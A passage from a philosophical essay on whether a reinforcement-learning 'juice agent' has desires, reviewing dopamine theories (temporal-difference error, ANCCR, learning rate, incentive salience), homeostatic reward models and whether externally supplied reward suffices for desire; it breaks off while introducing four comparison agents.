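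The experiment by Qian and colleagues with extra rewards was largely a reply to ANCCR. In both groups that got extra water, only half of all rewards now came after the original smell, so on a simple backward measure the smell lost equally much in both. Yet only unannounced water made the mice lick less in anticipation after the smell, in line with their dopamine responses. (The dopamine response also fell somewhat when a cue announced the extra water, although the paper's abstract describes it as unchanged.)

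A temporal-difference model can explain this only with the right assumptions about the wait between trials. A model with no states for the wait predicts no drop in either group, while one that tracks time perfectly throughout the wait predicts a drop in both. Qian and colleagues found that models between these two extremes can explain the result. Recurrent neural networks that they trained with temporal-difference errors developed something similar without a preset division of the time into states. *What dopamine teaches depends on what the brain believes* (2025), a commentary in the same journal issue, interprets the findings as reaffirming temporal-difference learning against recent challenges.

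Jeong and colleagues reply that the mice probably treated the two smells as alike because both led to water. If so, when rewards were announced, every drop still followed a smell of that kind, which would protect the original association. They note that Qian's mice learned to respond to the new smell very quickly, as expected if they were generalising from the old one.

Researchers also have new evidence for ANCCR. They taught mice that each of two tones, A and B, led to sugar water half the time, and then stopped rewarding A. Some mice heard only A in this phase. When A later led to sugar again, they recovered their anticipatory licking within a few trials. Other mice had rewarded B trials mixed in with the unrewarded A trials. They relearned A about as slowly as they had first learned it, and 40% never did. According to ANCCR, every drop of sugar that came without A had weakened the memory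 that A comes before sugar. When the researchers suppressed dopamine at the time of those drops, mice trained with the mixed trials recovered their response to A quickly.

Hidden contexts could still explain the result if the rewarded B trials made the phase resemble the original training, so that the mice updated their original memory of A instead of starting a new one. Jeong and colleagues therefore gave another group five days of unrewarded A alone, followed by days of rewarded B. Under the hidden-context explanation, the original memory of A should have been protected before the rewarded B trials began, but these mice also relearned A slowly.

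This result supports ANCCR, because the theories made opposite predictions. However, it comes from a preprint by the laboratory that invented the model, and it tests how memories disappear more directly than it tests what a burst of dopamine signals. Each side has also needed an extra assumption about how mice divide up their experience. Qian and colleagues made one about the time between trials, and Jeong and colleagues made one about which smells count as the same. As of 2026, neither side has conceded, and temporal-difference theorists can fall back on an argument by Campbell and colleagues that the circuit between the accumbens and the midbrain computes a temporal-difference error whether or not the theory correctly describes how animals behave.

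### How much to learn from each reward

*Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* (Burke, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) is a second challenge from the same laboratory. The researchers played mice a tone shortly before giving them sugar water, then waited either one minute or ten minutes before the next trial. Mice took an average of 94 trials to learn with one-minute waits and 8.8 with ten-minute waits. The total time was therefore about the same, as if nine out of ten trials in the faster schedule had taught the mice nothing. The dopamine response to the tone appeared after 36 and 3.6 trials respectively, a similar ratio.

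The researchers tested some obvious explanations. Mice that had one-minute waits but only six trials a day learned no faster per trial, even if they stayed in the apparatus for another 55 minutes. The rule was inaccurate when the wait was an hour, predicting that mice would learn in 1.3 trials when they needed 3.6.

The juice agent would not produce this pattern, because its step size α is fixed and it learns the same amount from a drop of juice however long it has waited. But this seems to be a problem with α more than with δ. When Burke and colleagues scaled the learning rate of a temporal-difference model by the time between rewards, its fit to the mice's licking improved a great deal, from 445.5 to 352.7 on a measure where lower is better. ANCCR scored 347.2. The adjusted model still needed more total time to learn when waits were longer, and it got the final size of the dopamine response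 wrong. In *Learning depends on the information conveyed by temporal relationships between events* (2024), Balsam, Simpson and colleagues offer another alternative, in which learning depends on how much information a cue provides about when reward will come.

Coddington, Lindo and Dudman (2023), in *Mesolimbic dopamine adapts the rate of learning from action*, go further and propose that dopamine itself acts as the learning rate α. In their model, a mouse's performance error is roughly how quickly it collected the water compared with what it expected. This error determines the direction in which the mouse's behaviour changes, and dopamine determines the size of the change.

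The idea that dopamine is the error and the idea that it sets the learning rate make the same prediction for many experiments, because more dopamine means more learning under both. Their predictions differ when the error is negative. Suppose the error is −0.2. If dopamine is the error, an extra burst worth 1 raises it to 0.8 and strengthens whatever the mouse just did. If dopamine sets the learning rate, doubling the dopamine leaves the error at −0.2 and weakens that behavior twice as much.

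Coddington and colleagues compared trials on which mice were already licking when water arrived with trials on which they weren't. A mouse that is already licking has little room to do better than it expects, so its performance errors tend to be negative. When it hasn't started licking, they tend to be positive. The researchers added a short burst of dopamine at the moment of reward, enough to roughly double the natural response. Five mice received the burst only on trials when they were already licking, and they ended up licking less in anticipation of the water. Six received it only on trials when they weren't, and they ended up licking more. If the burst had acted as a positive error or a simple reinforcer, the first group should have learned to lick early more often.

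A much stronger and longer burst did have that effect in a separate group of mice. Many of the older stimulation experiments also used strong bursts. The light trains in Steinberg's blocking experiment, for example, lasted about five times as long as a natural burst. Dopamine might therefore work as an error only when researchers supply far more of it than the brain does. But the experiment on mimicking natural reward found that brief activation was enough to reinforce an action, so the strength of the stimulation can't explain all the results.

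The closed-loop experiment used small groups, and its interpretation relies on an estimate of which trials had negative errors. Still, it is one of the few experiments in which extra dopamine made a rewarded behaviour less common, which the standard account cannot easily explain. Jeong and colleagues now write of an "emerging consensus" among alternative models that dopamine controls the rate of learning, but this consensus is limited to critics of the standard account. Campbell and colleagues' evidence that the circuit subtracts one value from the next favours the standard account. They also disagree with Coddington and colleagues, who assign the ventral striatum to the actor.

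Arpaly and Schroeder would have to adjust their theory if Coddington is right. A signal that sets the rate of learning has no positive or negative direction, so it can't be what makes a smile a reward for Juan. The performance error would do that, and dopamine would only amplify it. In the juice agent, δ determines both the direction and the size of each update.

### Wanting, liking and effort

All of these disputes concern learning. Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson argue that dopamine also makes a reward, or a cue for one, attractive and hard to ignore in the moment. They call this effect incentive salience, or "wanting", in quotation marks to distinguish it from "liking", the pleasure of getting the reward, and from ordinary desire, such as thinking a holiday would be nice.

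Researchers judge how much a rat likes a taste by its facial reactions. Rats lick their lips at sugar and gape at something bitter. Rats that have lost nearly all their dopamine still lick their lips at sugar. Mutant mice with too much dopamine go after sweet food more eagerly than normal mice, but their facial reactions show no extra liking. These findings count against Morillo's view of dopamine release as pleasure, and they suggest that dopamine has a role in desire besides its role in learning.

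Mike Robinson and Berridge taught rats that a lever's appearance meant a squirt of disgustingly salty water in the mouth, and the rats learned to shrink away from the lever. The researchers then used drugs to put the rats in a state of severe salt need, which they had never experienced before. The next time the lever appeared, the rats rushed up to it and nibbled it, before tasting any salt in their new condition.

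The juice agent couldn't do this. After training, its value for the lever would stay negative until it tried the salt again and found it rewarding. Pober's theory can explain the rats' behavior only if their reward system calculates the expected reward afresh from the state of the body, because everything they had learned about the lever was bad. The lever's attraction changed without new experience, whereas the rats in Balleine's experiments didn't press more for a food until they had tasted it while hungry. Being drawn to a cue and working for a food therefore apparently depend on different processes.

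Studies of effort give further evidence that dopamine matters at the moment of action. John Salamone and colleagues let rats choose between pressing a lever for tasty pellets and eating plain chow that lay free in the cage. Rats normally press a lot, but after losing dopamine in the accumbens they press less and eat more chow. They still prefer the pellets when both foods are free, so the loss seems to reduce the work they will do for the pellets without changing their preference. Halbout, Marshall and colleagues (2019), in *Mesolimbic dopamine projections mediate cue-motivated reward seeking but not reward retrieval*, likewise found that mesolimbic dopamine pathways matter when a cue prompts a rat to seek a reward, but not when the rat goes to collect it.

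Coddington and colleagues, however, found no immediate effect when they boosted the dopamine response to a cue on some trials. The mice licked at the same average rate, 2.3 times a second, as on other trials. But the water came whatever the mice did, so the experiment provides little evidence about effort, and the researchers allow that other situations may differ.

In the juice agent, δ drives learning but does not affect the action the agent is currently choosing. *Putting desire on a budget* (2012) distinguishes learning about value from expressing value already learned, and argues that a temporal-difference framework can include both. A designer could add something like the expression of learned value by multiplying the actor's preferences by a dopamine-like gain. If the agent's preference for pressing exceeds its preference for not pressing by 2, the soft-max rule gives it an 88% chance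 of pressing. A gain of 2 raises that to 98%, and a gain of 0.25 lowers it to 62%. The gain couldn't be δ, because in the trained agent δ is 0 during the delay, when the agent presses. It would have to be a slower signal, such as a running average of recent errors or of reward.

People who think the reward theory leaves something out of desire usually complain that a desire should push someone to act now. Incentive salience is a much better candidate for that push than a learning signal is. If desire consists in incentive salience, the standard actor-critic agent reproduces the wrong function of dopamine. Schroeder can reply that learning is the nature of desire and the push is a normal effect of it. But the natural-kind argument was supposed to find the common cause of what desires typically do. If dopamine causes both the push and the learning, the argument gives no obvious reason to pick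 the learning.

### If dopamine doesn't carry the error

The argument from dopamine to artificial desire combines a neuroscientific claim, that dopamine carries a temporal-difference error, with a philosophical claim, that desire requires a learning signal. Either could be true without the other. If Berridge is right about what desire is, even a perfect match between dopamine and δ would be no evidence of whether the juice agent wants juice.

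If the philosophical claim is true but the neuroscientific one is false, because dopamine turns out to mark causes or to set the rate of learning, the juice agent still meets the requirement. It has a learning signal regardless of what dopamine does, since its δ still strengthens the actions that lead to juice.

Meeting this requirement is necessary for having desires but not sufficient, since Sinhababu's Creatures of Habit also meet it and seem to want nothing. To conclude that the agent has desires, one needs the full reward theory. The main support for that theory, the natural-kind argument, starts from what the dopamine system does in animals. If that system doesn't compute the temporal-difference error δ, someone has to decide how closely a program must resemble the system to count as having desires.

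On a loose standard, any signal that strengthens behaviour according to its results is enough for desire. The juice agent then qualifies, but so does a program that waits until the end of each episode and reinforces whatever it did in the best ones, without a critic or a temporal-difference error. On a strict standard, the program has to perform the same computation as the brain. If the brain learns by looking back from rewards, a program that runs ANCCR and acts on what it learns would be a better candidate for desire than any actor-critic. Pober defines the reward system partly by the computation it performs, which is closer to the strict standard, so his case for artificial desire depends on the neuroscience more than Schroeder's has to.

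## Where reward comes from in animals and in artificial agents

An agent that learns from reward needs some way to determine what counts as reward. The juice agent's designer supplied a rule that returns 1 when juice arrives and 0 otherwise. A monkey's environment contains juice but provides no such number. Reinforcement learning treats reward as a signal that the environment sends through a separate channel, but for an animal, the taste of an apple is a sensation like any other, and the brain has to work out its value. Juechems and Summerfield (2019) call this the "reward paradox" in *Where does value come from?*

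### From the mouth and the gut to dopamine neurons

A drink of water affects dopamine neurons twice. Grove, Gray and colleagues (2022), in *Dopamine subsystems that track internal states*, recorded from these neurons in thirsty mice that could drink freely for five minutes. About 22% of the neurons became active in time with the mice's licking. About ten minutes after the mice started drinking, when the bottle was gone, a second, much longer wave of activity began in 39% of the neurons.

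The delay matched the time that water takes to reach the blood. When the mice drank salty water, which dehydrates them, the neurons responded to the licking but the second wave did not follow. When the researchers pumped plain water into the stomach, the second wave appeared without any drinking. Injections of water or concentrated salt into the abdomen raised or lowered the activity of many neurons as the concentration of the blood changed. Liquid food in the stomach also activated some dopamine neurons, but how strongly a neuron responded to food didn't predict how it responded to water.

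These signals take several routes. Dayan (2022), in *"Liking" as an early and editable draft of long-run affective value*, reviews evidence that information about nutrients travels from the gut up the vagus nerve to the dopamine system, though research groups disagree about which side of the nerve matters. For water, Grove and colleagues found a route through the lateral hypothalamus, a region deep in the brain that helps control eating and drinking. Silencing its inhibitory neurons abolished the late response. These neurons seem to act indirectly, by inhibiting local neurons that would otherwise inhibit the dopamine neurons. *Area-specific analysis of the distribution of hypothalamic neurons* suggests that the brain's thirst-sensing areas also act through local inhibitory neurons, but this still needs confirmation.

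Hormones provide a slower link. In *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, Keramati and Gutkin (2014) point out that dopamine neurons have receptors for ghrelin, which signals hunger and excites them, and for leptin and insulin, which signal stored energy and inhibit them.

Taste signals enter the brain through the brainstem, where bodily need already affects the response. According to *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding*, a lack of sodium changes how two brainstem relays, the nucleus of the solitary tract and the parabrachial nucleus, respond to salt. The parabrachial nucleus also carries signals of injury. Painful events briefly silence many dopamine neurons but excite some others.

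Need also changes the dopamine response to cues. In *Need-selective gating of dopamine neuron cue responses by real and virtual hunger*, Mamaligas, Berke and colleagues (2025) taught mice that one tone meant food was available and another meant water. On a standardised scale, the dopamine response in hungry mice peaked at 7.6 for the food tone and 4.6 for the water tone. In thirsty mice it peaked at 8.4 for water and 4.4 for food. Most of the neurons responded to both tones, so hunger doesn't simply switch on a separate set of food neurons. When the researchers used a drug to activate hunger-promoting neurons in well-fed mice, the average response to the food tone rose from 2.4 to about 6, while the response to the water tone didn't change significantly.

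These mice had heard both tones when hungry and when thirsty, so they could have learned the value of each tone in each condition, as a critic could if its state included hunger and thirst. Testing whether a need can change a cue's value without such learning requires giving an animal a need it has never had.

### The salt experiment

In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, Robinson and Berridge (2013) describe an experiment in which 12 rats came to nibble a lever that they had learned to avoid. This lever signaled a squirt of salt solution about three times as salty as seawater, a second lever signaled sugar water, and a third signaled nothing. After at least 50 pairings, the rats turned away from the salt lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the opposite wall, and nibbled the sugar lever.

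The researchers then used injections to give the rats a strong need for sodium and tested them without any liquid. The rats went up to the salt lever within seconds of its first appearance, but showed no more interest than before in the other two levers. They tasted the salt again only after this test, and their faces now showed mostly pleasure. Once their sodium had returned to normal, the lever lost much of its attraction, although they hadn't tasted the strong solution since.

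In other rats, the researchers measured Fos, a protein that neurons produce after being active. The salt lever and sodium need together raised Fos more than fourfold in the part of the midbrain that contains dopamine neurons, and by much more in parts of the nucleus accumbens. Need alone produced smaller increases in fewer areas. The dopamine system therefore probably contributes, but that part of the midbrain also contains other kinds of neuron.

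Robinson and Berridge think the rats had stored what the lever predicted, an intense saltiness, and that their brains worked out afresh what saltiness was worth in the body's present condition. They use a formula that can be simplified to

attraction of the cue = r + log κ + γV(s′)

where r is the learned value of the cue and κ reflects the state of the body. Suppose r = −2 and V(s′) = 0. In the condition in which the rat was trained, κ is 1 and log κ is 0, so the attraction is −2. If salt need raises κ to 20, log κ is about 3 and the attraction becomes +1. A formula that multiplied r by κ would give −40, and the rat would be more disgusted than ever.

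However, a single κ for the whole animal doesn't work, because it would also have raised the attraction of the control lever from 0 to 3, and the rats ignored that lever. κ has to be specific to salt, which makes it close to a rule for how good saltiness is at each level of sodium. The rats had never lacked sodium before, so they presumably didn't learn this rule.

*A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* describes earlier experiments with a similar result, in which rats short of sodium drank a bitter or sour liquid they had tasted only mixed with salt. In such cases, the animal has its own reward rule and can apply it to something it only expects. The juice agent has no access to its designer's rule, but a designer could build a different agent that predicted its next sensations and applied a reward rule to the predictions.

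### Reward as a return towards balance

Keramati and Gutkin propose a formula for such a rule. They describe the body's condition H by several quantities hᵢ, such as blood sugar and temperature, each with a set point hᵢ* that the body tries to maintain. The drive, D, is the distance from the set points:

D(H) = (Σᵢ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

If something the animal eats or drinks changes its condition by K, the reward is the resulting fall in drive:

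r = D(H) − D(H + K)

The constants n and m determine how steeply the drive grows. When n = 4, m = 2 and only one quantity is away from its set point, the drive is the square of the shortfall. Suppose an animal is 3 units short of food, and each bite supplies 1 unit.

| Bite | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 9 | 4 | 5 |
| Second | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Third | 1 | 0 | 1 |
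| Fourth | 0 | 1 | −1 |

The same food is worth less with each bite and becomes a punishment once the animal overshoots its need. Thirst also lowers the value of food. If the animal is also 3 units short of water, the first bite reduces the drive from √162 to √97, so its reward is about 2.9 instead of 5. Keramati and Gutkin compare this with evidence that hunger inhibits sexual behaviour. Earlier models multiplied the amount of food by the degree of hunger, which produces neither the penalty for overshooting nor the effect of thirst.

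Keramati and Gutkin also prove that an animal that maximises discounted reward of this kind will keep its total discounted deviation from the set points as small as possible. When time runs in steps, one can see why by splitting the reward in two:

D(H) − D(H′) = [D(H) − γD(H′)] − (1 − γ)D(H′)

The part in square brackets is a potential-based shaping reward with Φ = −D, so it doesn't affect which policies are best. The remaining term is a small penalty at every step for being away from the set points. If γ were 1, this penalty would vanish, and an animal would have no reason to avoid weeks of near-starvation as long as it was well fed at the end. On this theory, reward protects the body partly because the animal discounts the future.

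The formula also explains why an animal might upset its own balance before an expected disturbance. In one experiment, animals received a daily cue followed by an injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature. Over eight days the drop in temperature faded. On the ninth day the cue came without the alcohol, and their temperature rose above normal. They had learned to warm up in response to the cue, which keeps the total deviation small when alcohol follows.

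Digestion is too slow to explain dopamine neurons' immediate response to food. Keramati and Gutkin therefore suggest that the brain estimates K from the taste and calculates the reward from that estimate. On this account, saccharin is rewarding because its taste leads the brain to expect energy that saccharin doesn't provide. They cite an experiment in which thirsty animals learned to peck a key for water in the mouth but not for water delivered into the stomach.

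The newer mouse experiments show that taste can't be the whole explanation. Grove and colleagues report that mice quickly learned to prefer one of two fluids solely because it rehydrated them better, and that silencing dopamine neurons after the mice had drunk prevented this learning. The two results may be compatible, because a mouse that has tasted a fluid can associate its flavour with the later benefit, while an animal with water delivered to its stomach can associate the benefit only with its memory of pecking.

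### Taste as a first draft

Dayan has a different account of what taste contributes. He asks why an animal should need both liking and wanting, which Berridge distinguishes. He proposes that liking is an early estimate of how good something will be for the animal in the long run. The gut's later assessment drives wanting and can override that estimate.

He models liking as a shaping function, φ, which goes up when the animal tastes something sweet and comes back down when the gut has assessed it. Without discounting, the error is

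δ = r + [φ(s′) − φ(s)] + V(s′) − V(s)

For example, suppose an animal hears a bell, tastes something sweet, and then digests it. The reward r at digestion is 1 for sugar and 0 for a calorie-free sweetener. Let φ be 1 while the animal waits for digestion and 0 otherwise. Let α = 0.5, and let all values start at 0. The value of the bell then changes as follows.

| Trial | Sugar, with liking | Sugar, without liking | Sweetener, with liking |
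|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Two | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Three | 0.875 | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| Four | 0.94 | 0.69 | 0.25 |
| After long training | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Liking makes the animal learn about sugar faster and also makes the sweetener attractive at first. But φ must fall again when the gut detects no nutrients, and the resulting negative errors gradually cancel the bell's value. Dayan's simulations show the same pattern. He didn't know of an experiment that had tested it with flavours whose sweetness and nutritional value varied independently.

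Keramati and Gutkin explain overeating by adding a fixed bonus for tasty food to their reward. In the earlier example, a bonus of 1.5 would raise the reward for the fourth bite from −1 to 0.5, so the animal would eat it, but not a fifth. Unlike Dayan's φ, this bonus is never offset by a later loss of reward, so a delicious food with no nutritional value would stay attractive forever. Dayan cites experiments suggesting that overconsumption depends on what happens in the gut, not on an appealing taste. However, many people enjoy diet drinks for years, which is a difficulty for a theory that predicts the attraction should wear off, unless caffeine or something else in the drink sustains it.

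The model also requires the brain to remember which food a later signal from the gut belongs to. Dayan cites evidence that animals often get this wrong when nutritious and non-nutritious pellets come less than two minutes apart.

Dayan also raises the possibility that the gut's assessment is itself only a provisional estimate of something like how long the animal will live. Evolution would then have supplied only shaping functions and no final reward. As with Keramati and Gutkin's formula, these functions could guide behaviour only if the animal discounted the future, because otherwise the gains and losses would cancel over a lifetime.

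### Rewards that designers write

In artificial agents, the reward usually comes from a short piece of code. Juechems and Summerfield give the example of a researcher who trains a self-driving car by assigning rewards for reaching the destination quickly and penalties for breaking traffic laws. In a video game, a program receives each increase in the score directly, through an input reserved for it. A person playing the same game has to read the score on the screen, along with everything else shown there, and may not care about it.

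The points an artificial agent receives as reward usually have no further effect once it has learned from them, whereas food stays in an animal's body as energy and makes the next meal less valuable.

A designer can make the reward for juice depend on hunger by including hunger in the environment's state. Juechems and Summerfield accept this as a possible way to think about hunger, but find it less convincing for everything else that affects value. A hamburger may be worth less to someone who is nervous about an exam, or to a committed vegetarian, and it would be strange to call nerves or moral views part of a person's environment. Homeostatic agents are an intermediate case, because their reward depends on their own condition but a researcher still chose the set points. *Computational Mechanisms of Osmoregulation*, for example, describes a simulated agent that approaches or avoids salt,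 depending on its concentration, to keep its internal sodium balanced.

Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto proposed in 2009 that a designer could search for a reward function instead of writing one by hand. The designer tries many reward functions, lets an agent learn from each, and judges the results by a separate measure of success, much as natural selection selects animals by their offspring. The agent learns only from its reward and never receives the measure of success.

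The best reward function may differ from the measure of success. Suppose success is measured by how much juice an agent collects in its lifetime, and the agent has to press a lever to turn on a light, after which juice follows immediately. If only juice is rewarded and α = 0.5, pressing produces no positive error until the second successful trial, and that error is only 0.5. If the light also carries a reward of 1, pressing produces an error of 1 the first time. In a short life, the agent with the additional reward will probably collect more juice, so the search would favour that reward. But if the agent could turn the light on repeatedly without waiting for juice, the same reward might lead it to do nothing else.

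This gives a rough picture of how animals could come to want sweet things and sex without any idea of reproductive success. It also shows how a reward function can have a purpose that no part of the agent represents.

Some agents calculate part of their reward from their own experience. A designer might reward an agent for reaching unfamiliar states, with a bonus of 1 for the first visit to a state, ½ for the second and ⅓ for the third. Or she might reward learning progress, the amount by which the agent's predictions improve. If the agent's average error in predicting how a toy moves falls from 0.8 to 0.5, the reward is 0.3. An agent rewarded for making prediction errors could watch coin tosses forever, but one rewarded for learning progress would get no reward from them in the long run, because it can't get better at predicting them.

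Some artificial agents generate their own rewards for novelty or progress. According to Juechems and Summerfield, these rewards often speed up learning, and they resemble the curiosity that makes a kitten chase string. Dayan describes a related theory of taste in art, in which people like a picture partly because looking at it makes their visual system better at processing what it is likely to see next. Most of these artificial agents also receive a reward from outside, however, so the self-generated reward doesn't fully explain where reward comes from. Even when it is the only reward, the designer still decides that novelty or progress should count.

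### What reward could correspond to in a natural agent

The nativist view that reward consists only of innate signals fits most of the evidence from taste, the gut and sodium. De Font-Reaulx (2026) points out in *Evidentialism about Reward* that it also fits temporal-difference learning, because innate signals supply a simple number that doesn't have to be learned.

His main objection is that nativism makes everything else people care about a means to those innate signals. Someone who loves her children, or spends her life on a mathematical problem, would ultimately be after food, sex and safety, or the brain's response to them. If the signal itself is what matters, the best possible life would be spent pressing a button that produces it. A nativist can reply that innate signals explain how people acquired their interests but are not what those interests aim at. That seems right, but it gives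 up the standard theory's other claim about reward, that it is what the person is trying to get.

Juechems and Summerfield suggest a goal-based view of reward, in which people acquire set points for things like wealth, health and moral worth, and getting closer to any of them is rewarding in the same way as drinking when thirsty. On this view, a student who decides to become a lawyer finds progress towards law school rewarding because it brings her closer to her goal. Juechems and Summerfield cite a study of taxi drivers who tended to go home once they had earned a certain amount, even on days when customers were plentiful.

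In another experiment, people ran a virtual zoo and earned rewards according to whichever was smaller, the number of lions or the number of elephants. With 2 lions and 6 elephants, a player earned 2 units. Activity in part of the prefrontal cortex tracked how far a choice restored the balance between the animals, regardless of their total number. This is only modest support for the theory, because the rules rewarded people for keeping the numbers balanced. A preference for balance in that game doesn't show that people ordinarily treat wealth or moral worth as set points.

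The larger problem is where the goals come from. In reinforcement learning, an agent adopts goals because they lead to reward. If reward is progress towards a goal, that explanation is circular. Juechems and Summerfield admit this, and say they don't know how people arrive at their goals. They suggest that some goals grow out of simpler needs and that others come from friends or advertising. But a goal that grows out of hunger looks like a means to food, as the nativist said, and a friend's suggestion doesn't explain why a person takes up one goal and not another.

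De Font-Reaulx thinks both views wrongly treat what trains the agent as also being what the agent is after. On his view, which he calls evidentialism, a reward signal is evidence about a further quantity, "basic value", which the mind tries to estimate and maximise. He compares this with vision, where the brain uses signals from the retina to estimate how far away an object is, but the estimate is about the object, not the retina.

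This explains how people can change what they want without receiving any new reward. In his example, someone wants a donut, reads that it contains 600 calories, and wants it less. This also explains what is wrong with pressing the button, since the resulting signal would be misleading evidence, like an optical illusion that one has caused on purpose.

The learning rule can stay the same. Suppose eating an apple has a basic value of 1, and the signal is 0.5 half the time and 1.5 the other half. With a small step size, temporal-difference learning brings the estimate close to 1. If a cake has a basic value of 0.5 but always produces a signal of 2, the estimate goes to 2 and stays there. De Font-Reaulx accepts that learning fails in such cases unless the animal has some other way to correct the estimate, such as reasoning.

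An obvious objection is that nobody has said what basic value is. De Font-Reaulx replies that it is whatever quantity in the mind has the role of regulating how strongly a person is motivated. It needn't be a real property of anything in the world. For example, Kurt tries to maximise holiness, and we can explain his behaviour whether or not anything is holy.

The reply works for Kurt because we already know what he is trying to estimate, but it helps less with the cake. If the signal for cake is 2 and the person is motivated accordingly, but the cake's basic value is 0.5, something has to make 0.5 the correct value and the signal wrong. Basic value's role in motivation can't do that, because the estimate of 2 has the same role. Dayan's theory can handle this more easily, since the gut can show that a sweet taste was misleading. But de Font-Reaulx wants basic value to cover love and science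 as well, and no organ can later show whether the signal for those was wrong.

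## Whether an internal learning signal is enough when the reward comes from outside

The juice agent computes its own prediction errors, but its designer decides what counts as a reward. Anyone who thinks the agent wants juice therefore has to hold that an internal learning signal is enough for desire, wherever the reward comes from.

### Why the source might not matter

Arpaly and Schroeder define a reward by the learning it triggers, without mentioning where the reward comes from. The agent meets the learning part of this definition because the temporal-difference error, δ, changes its dispositions. The agent also computes δ using its own value estimates, so how much it learns from a drop of juice depends on what it already expects.

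Most things that reward animals also come from outside them. A monkey gets its juice from an experimenter, and a child gets praise from her parents.

Singh, Lewis and colleagues point out in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* that the source and meaning of reward make no difference to reinforcement learning algorithms. They also think that the usual picture, in which the environment sends the agent its reward, is misleading for animals. They divide the environment into an external part, which is the world around the animal, and an internal part, which is everything in the animal except the part that learns and decides. The internal environment includes the muscles and the systems that produce reward signals. On this view, all of an animal's reward signals come from outside the learner but from inside the animal.

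The monkey's case supports sufficiency, because it shows that a learner can receive its reward from elsewhere and still belong to a creature that wants things. But the monkey's learning circuits and reward-producing systems are parts of the same animal, whereas the juice agent isn't part of a larger creature that also produces its reward. A defender of sufficiency could count the agent and its reward rule together as the creature, since both may run in the same program and the programmer chooses which file contains the rule. Whether that would help depends on why it should matter that reward comes from inside.

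External feedback is also one of five ingredients in Butlin's account of how functions and goals arise. The others are an entity whose features can persist or change, an environment, inputs from the environment, and outputs that affect it. The feedback determines which features persist. Butlin sets aside theories of minimal agency that focus on living things. On his account, the juice agent has a goal partly because its environment rewards it. But he uses "goal" in a thin sense that doesn't imply wanting, so his account supports only the claim that an internal learning signal with external reward is enough for learning and for goals in that sense.

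### Worth that arrives ready-made

One argument that an internal learning signal is not enough starts from the reward paradox that Juechems and Summerfield describe. An animal's brain has to work out what a taste is worth, whereas the juice agent receives the number 1 as its reward.

Haas (2023), in *The Evaluative Mind*, explains why an external source of reward causes no difficulty in machine learning, where researchers use reward to communicate what they want the artificial agent to achieve. No one does this for animals, so Haas assumes that minds assign reward to what they sense through some process below conscious thought, and leaves open how they do it.

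If reward is the designer's message, it seems to reflect what she wants rather than what the agent wants. If she changed the reward for juice from 1 to −1, the agent would learn to avoid juice as readily as it had learned to seek it. The reward theory, as worded, also seems to require more from the agent. On this theory, to want juice is to *constitute* it as a reward, and the agent does only part of this, because its update rules make the reward signal r affect learning but the designer's rule makes juice produce r.

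Animals don't choose what is rewarding either, which is a problem for this argument. According to Juechems and Summerfield, some researchers have called dopamine neurons a "reward retina", as if the neurons sensed reward directly. Juechems and Summerfield think this description leaves out a lot, but they accept that needs such as hunger have dedicated pathways to those neurons. Evolution made sugar rewarding to a newborn baby much as the designer made juice rewarding to the agent. The remaining difference is that the mechanism is inside the baby but outside the agent. This difference in location seems too slight to determine whether something has desires, unless something more important depends on it.

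### Reward without a representation of what earned it

Schroeder's definition requires representations of P to contribute to the learning signal, and whether an agent meets this requirement may depend on where its reward comes from. Pober describes an animal's reward system as computing how much reward the animal is getting from perceptual and cognitive representations of its surroundings and information about its body. In the standard artificial agent, as with the pole-balancer with the faulty sensor, the agent's representation of its situation has no influence on what rewards it.

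This argument is better than the one about ready-made worth because it relies only on what the theory requires. A defender might reply that the reward signal r represents the juice, since the two always occur together in training. But then r would have to be both the representation and what the representation contributes to.

The argument counts only against a common way of building artificial agents, though, because a designer can make the reward r depend on what the agent represents.

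### Whether the agent has to need something

The most general objection is that reward in animals depends on their needs. Water is good for a thirsty mouse, which will die without it. Nothing is good or bad for the juice agent, so on this view its "reward" is not really a reward, however the agent computes it.

Butlin considers a claim of this sort about pleasant and unpleasant experiences, which is that only living, self-maintaining systems have the interests such experiences require. He replies in three steps:

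1. Animals have pleasant and unpleasant experiences associated with external events, such as reproduction.
2. Non-living systems can replicate the internal processes that underlie these experiences.
3. Conscious experiences depend on internal features.

If all three are true, being non-living doesn't by itself rule out such experiences. The first step matters because mating does little to maintain an animal's own body, so the experiences can't all be about self-maintenance.

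His reply concerns conscious experience and doesn't automatically apply to desire. Someone can accept that how an experience feels depends only on what is inside a creature, and still think that what it wants depends partly on its history or surroundings. Schroeder can replace the third step, because his theory places desires in the way a creature is organised, but anyone who rejects the theory can also reject the replacement.

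In the 1940s the psychologist Clark Hull made a version of the argument from needs. He proposed that all behaviour comes from needs such as hunger and thirst, or from drives learned through association with them, and that meeting a need is what reinforces behaviour. Singh and colleagues describe the evidence that led most psychologists to reject this. Hungry rats will sometimes explore an unfamiliar place instead of eating, and rats will cross an electrified grid to reach one. Monkeys press a bar to look out of a window, and Harry Harlow's monkeys worked for hours on mechanical puzzles with no other reward.

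The chance to explore keeps motivating animals even when food doesn't follow it. This counts against the explanation Hull's followers could give, that these animals had learned to associate exploring with food, because a learned cue loses its power unless food keeps following it. Children also start exploring very soon after birth, before they could have learned much about what it leads to.

Curiosity probably helped the animals' ancestors to survive and reproduce, and a defender of the argument can use this to connect curiosity with need. But that connection is in the past, and the monkey at the window may get nothing from the view that it needs now. If its ancestors' needs are enough, the defender also has to explain why a designer's purposes couldn't be enough for an artificial agent.

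Giving the juice agent a need wouldn't obviously help either. Suppose the designer attaches a battery that each drop of juice recharges, and the program shuts down for good if the battery runs out. The agent now needs juice in a fairly ordinary sense. But the reward rule, the critic and the actor still guide its learning and behaviour as before, so it is hard to believe that the battery gave it a new desire. More would change if she also made r depend on how empty the battery was, as in the homeostatic models. But the change that mattered would then be in how the agent gets its reward, and a designer could make that change using a number that represented nothing the agent needed.

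### Four agents with the same errors

The arguments are easier to compare using agents that differ only in how they get their reward. Suppose four such agents learn to press the lever for juice, with the same starting values and the same luck.

- The **simulator agent** is the original design. The simulator sends it r = 1 when juice arrives.
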